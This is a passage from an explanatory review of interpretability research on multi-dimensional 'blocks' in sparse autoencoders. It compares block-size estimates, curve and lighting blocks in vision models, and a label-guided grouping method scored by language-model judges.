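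The advantage was less consistent for the Vanilla variant. Its best block size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes best. This conflicts with the paper's claim that all three variants describe representations more compactly than single directions. Fel and colleagues also caution that the differences between nearby block sizes were small.

### How many dimensions does a concept need?

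Fel and colleagues base their estimate of two to four dimensions per concept on the stable rank of each block. A block of b directions has a stable rank of 1 if all its variation lies along one direction, and b if the variation is spread evenly over all of them. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 directions.

However, the number of directions a block appears to use depends on the measure. Stable rank gives most weight to the strongest direction, while effective rank, also reported in the appendix, gives more weight to weaker ones. By effective rank, the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants used roughly 60 to 66% of a 16-dimensional block, or about ten dimensions, and the Group Lasso variant used about 17%, or fewer than three. "About three" is therefore a fair estimate of the number of dominant directions in a block, but not of all the directions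 it uses.

A block's number of dimensions may also differ from its number of concepts, as it did for the weekday circle. A three-dimensional block could contain three related concepts or one concept that follows a curved path, and we can't tell which from its rank.

### Curves, sunlight and pretzels

Fel and colleagues examined individual blocks in three networks. One was InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known group of curve-detecting neurons. Each neuron responds to curves facing a narrow range of directions, and ordinary sparse autoencoders had divided the directions even more finely. A single block covered every direction from 0 to 360 degrees.

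The block spreads one concept, the direction of a curve, over at least six dimensions, more than the two a simple circle needs. About 59% of its variation followed the cosine and sine of the curve's angle θ. Another 18% followed the cosine and sine of 2θ, which stay the same when a curve turns by 180 degrees, and 12% followed those of 3θ. With random noise of matching strength, each of the last two patterns accounted for only 0.04%, so they are not an artefact. They also help explain why some curve neurons respond in the same way to curves facing opposite directions.

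In DINOv3, the researchers looked for concepts that describe a scene instead of an object. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving a virtual sun around them. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. Because the researchers controlled the lighting, they knew the true amount of sunlight and could check that the sunlight block's strength rose and fell with it.

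Blocks were also better than single directions at detecting which kind of object a picture contained. But some of the improvement may come from the researchers' freedom to choose the most useful direction within a block for each kind of object, which they couldn't do with a single direction.

The last network, SDXL, generates images from text. When the researchers prompted it for a pretzel and set one of its blocks to different values during generation, it produced different kinds of pretzel. They then made grids of images for a hat, a man and a cup of coffee by varying the matching block across the values it normally takes. Neighbouring images looked similar, but Fel and colleagues say the axes of the grids had no clear meaning.

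So a person could name the whole block "pretzel" without being able to say what either axis changes. In terms of block-wise alignment, name transfer works for the block, but a person probably couldn't simulate the map inside it. Zaghw and colleagues proved that, for exact causal abstractions, edits to whole blocks can keep their meaning even when a person can't simulate that map. Unlike Mueller and colleagues, the researchers did not measure side effects in the pretzel images, so the images don't show whether changing the block affected other parts of the picture.

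To display a block, the researchers replace its arbitrary axes with the axes along which it varies most. As with VAEs, these may not match anything people can name. The researchers also doubt that the same blocks would suit language or video, where concepts may form hierarchies or change over time.

### Coherent and mixed groups

Even when one block has room for a concept, training may split the concept across several blocks. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, cite an analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram which found that this could happen to known factors in artificial data. Chang and Krutsylo try to prevent it with labels, using photographs in which people have outlined objects from 75 categories, such as birds and doughnuts. Before training, they point one block towards the representations of each category. Training then rewards blocks for being active on the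 object and for reconstructing how it differs from its surroundings.

The experiment compared four methods on DINOv3, each with 75 groups of directions. Vanilla, the variant by Fel and colleagues, uses no labels. Supervised Vanilla adds the rewards but not the special starting directions. SLiCS, an earlier method, learns a separate group for each category. For every group, three runs of the language model GPT-6.1 Sol examined the six image regions where the group responded most strongly, without being told which method produced the group. They judged whether three fixed pairs of regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object, part or material, and whether at least five of the six regions shared a theme. In another test, the methods received labels for only about half of the categories.

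| Method | Pairs with a shared meaning | Groups with a common theme | Pairs with a shared meaning, half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% | 99.4% | 79.9% |
| SLiCS | 83.4% | 97.1% | – |
| Supervised Vanilla | 67.9% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Vanilla | 59.9% | 66.1% | 60.4% |

Without labels, about 40% of the pairs shared no specific meaning, so many blocks apparently mixed unrelated things. One GGF group responded to baseball gloves in all six pictures, while the groups chosen for comparison from the other methods responded to assorted objects. A second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave lower scores but also ranked GGF first.

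Using only 75 groups probably made the unlabelled method look worse, because a method that has to reconstruct every kind of picture from so few groups is likely to put unrelated things together. Fel and colleagues used at least 4,096 blocks for DINOv3 in their main comparison. Chang and Krutsylo chose 75 so that SLiCS could have one group per category and the language models could examine every group.

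Labels also helped with categories the method had not seen labelled. One GGF group per category responded to 66% of the pictures containing such an object, compared with 57% for Vanilla, when both wrongly responded to about 5% of pictures without it. This makes it less likely that GGF had only memorised the labelled categories.

GGF was more coherent than Vanilla but reconstructed less of the variation in the representations: 76.9%, compared with 80.4%, when using 4,096 groups. The single GGF group that the researchers had matched to an object captured only 43% of the difference between that object and its surroundings, although this was twice as much as for Vanilla.

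### Do people read blocks more easily?

Neither Fel and colleagues nor Chang and Krutsylo report testing whether people understand blocks better than single directions. The evidence for blocks consists of shorter descriptions, better recovery of known shapes, chosen examples, and language models' judgements of each block's strongest responses. Those judgements show whether a block has one subject, but not whether anyone can tell what a change inside it means.

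The user study by De Santis and colleagues had encouraging results for groups of coordinates, but it did not test this either. The diagonal sliders in the study by Ross and colleagues suggest that a person who gets one slider per coordinate may know that the block represents "pretzel" and still struggle to produce a particular pretzel.

The reconstruction task from that study could test the difference. One group would try to match a target image by moving a point around a map of the pretzel block. Another would use sliders for the single directions that an ordinary sparse autoencoder finds for pretzels. A third would use sliders for the block's own coordinates, to show whether any advantage came from the block or from the map. All three sets of controls would need to be capable of producing the target.
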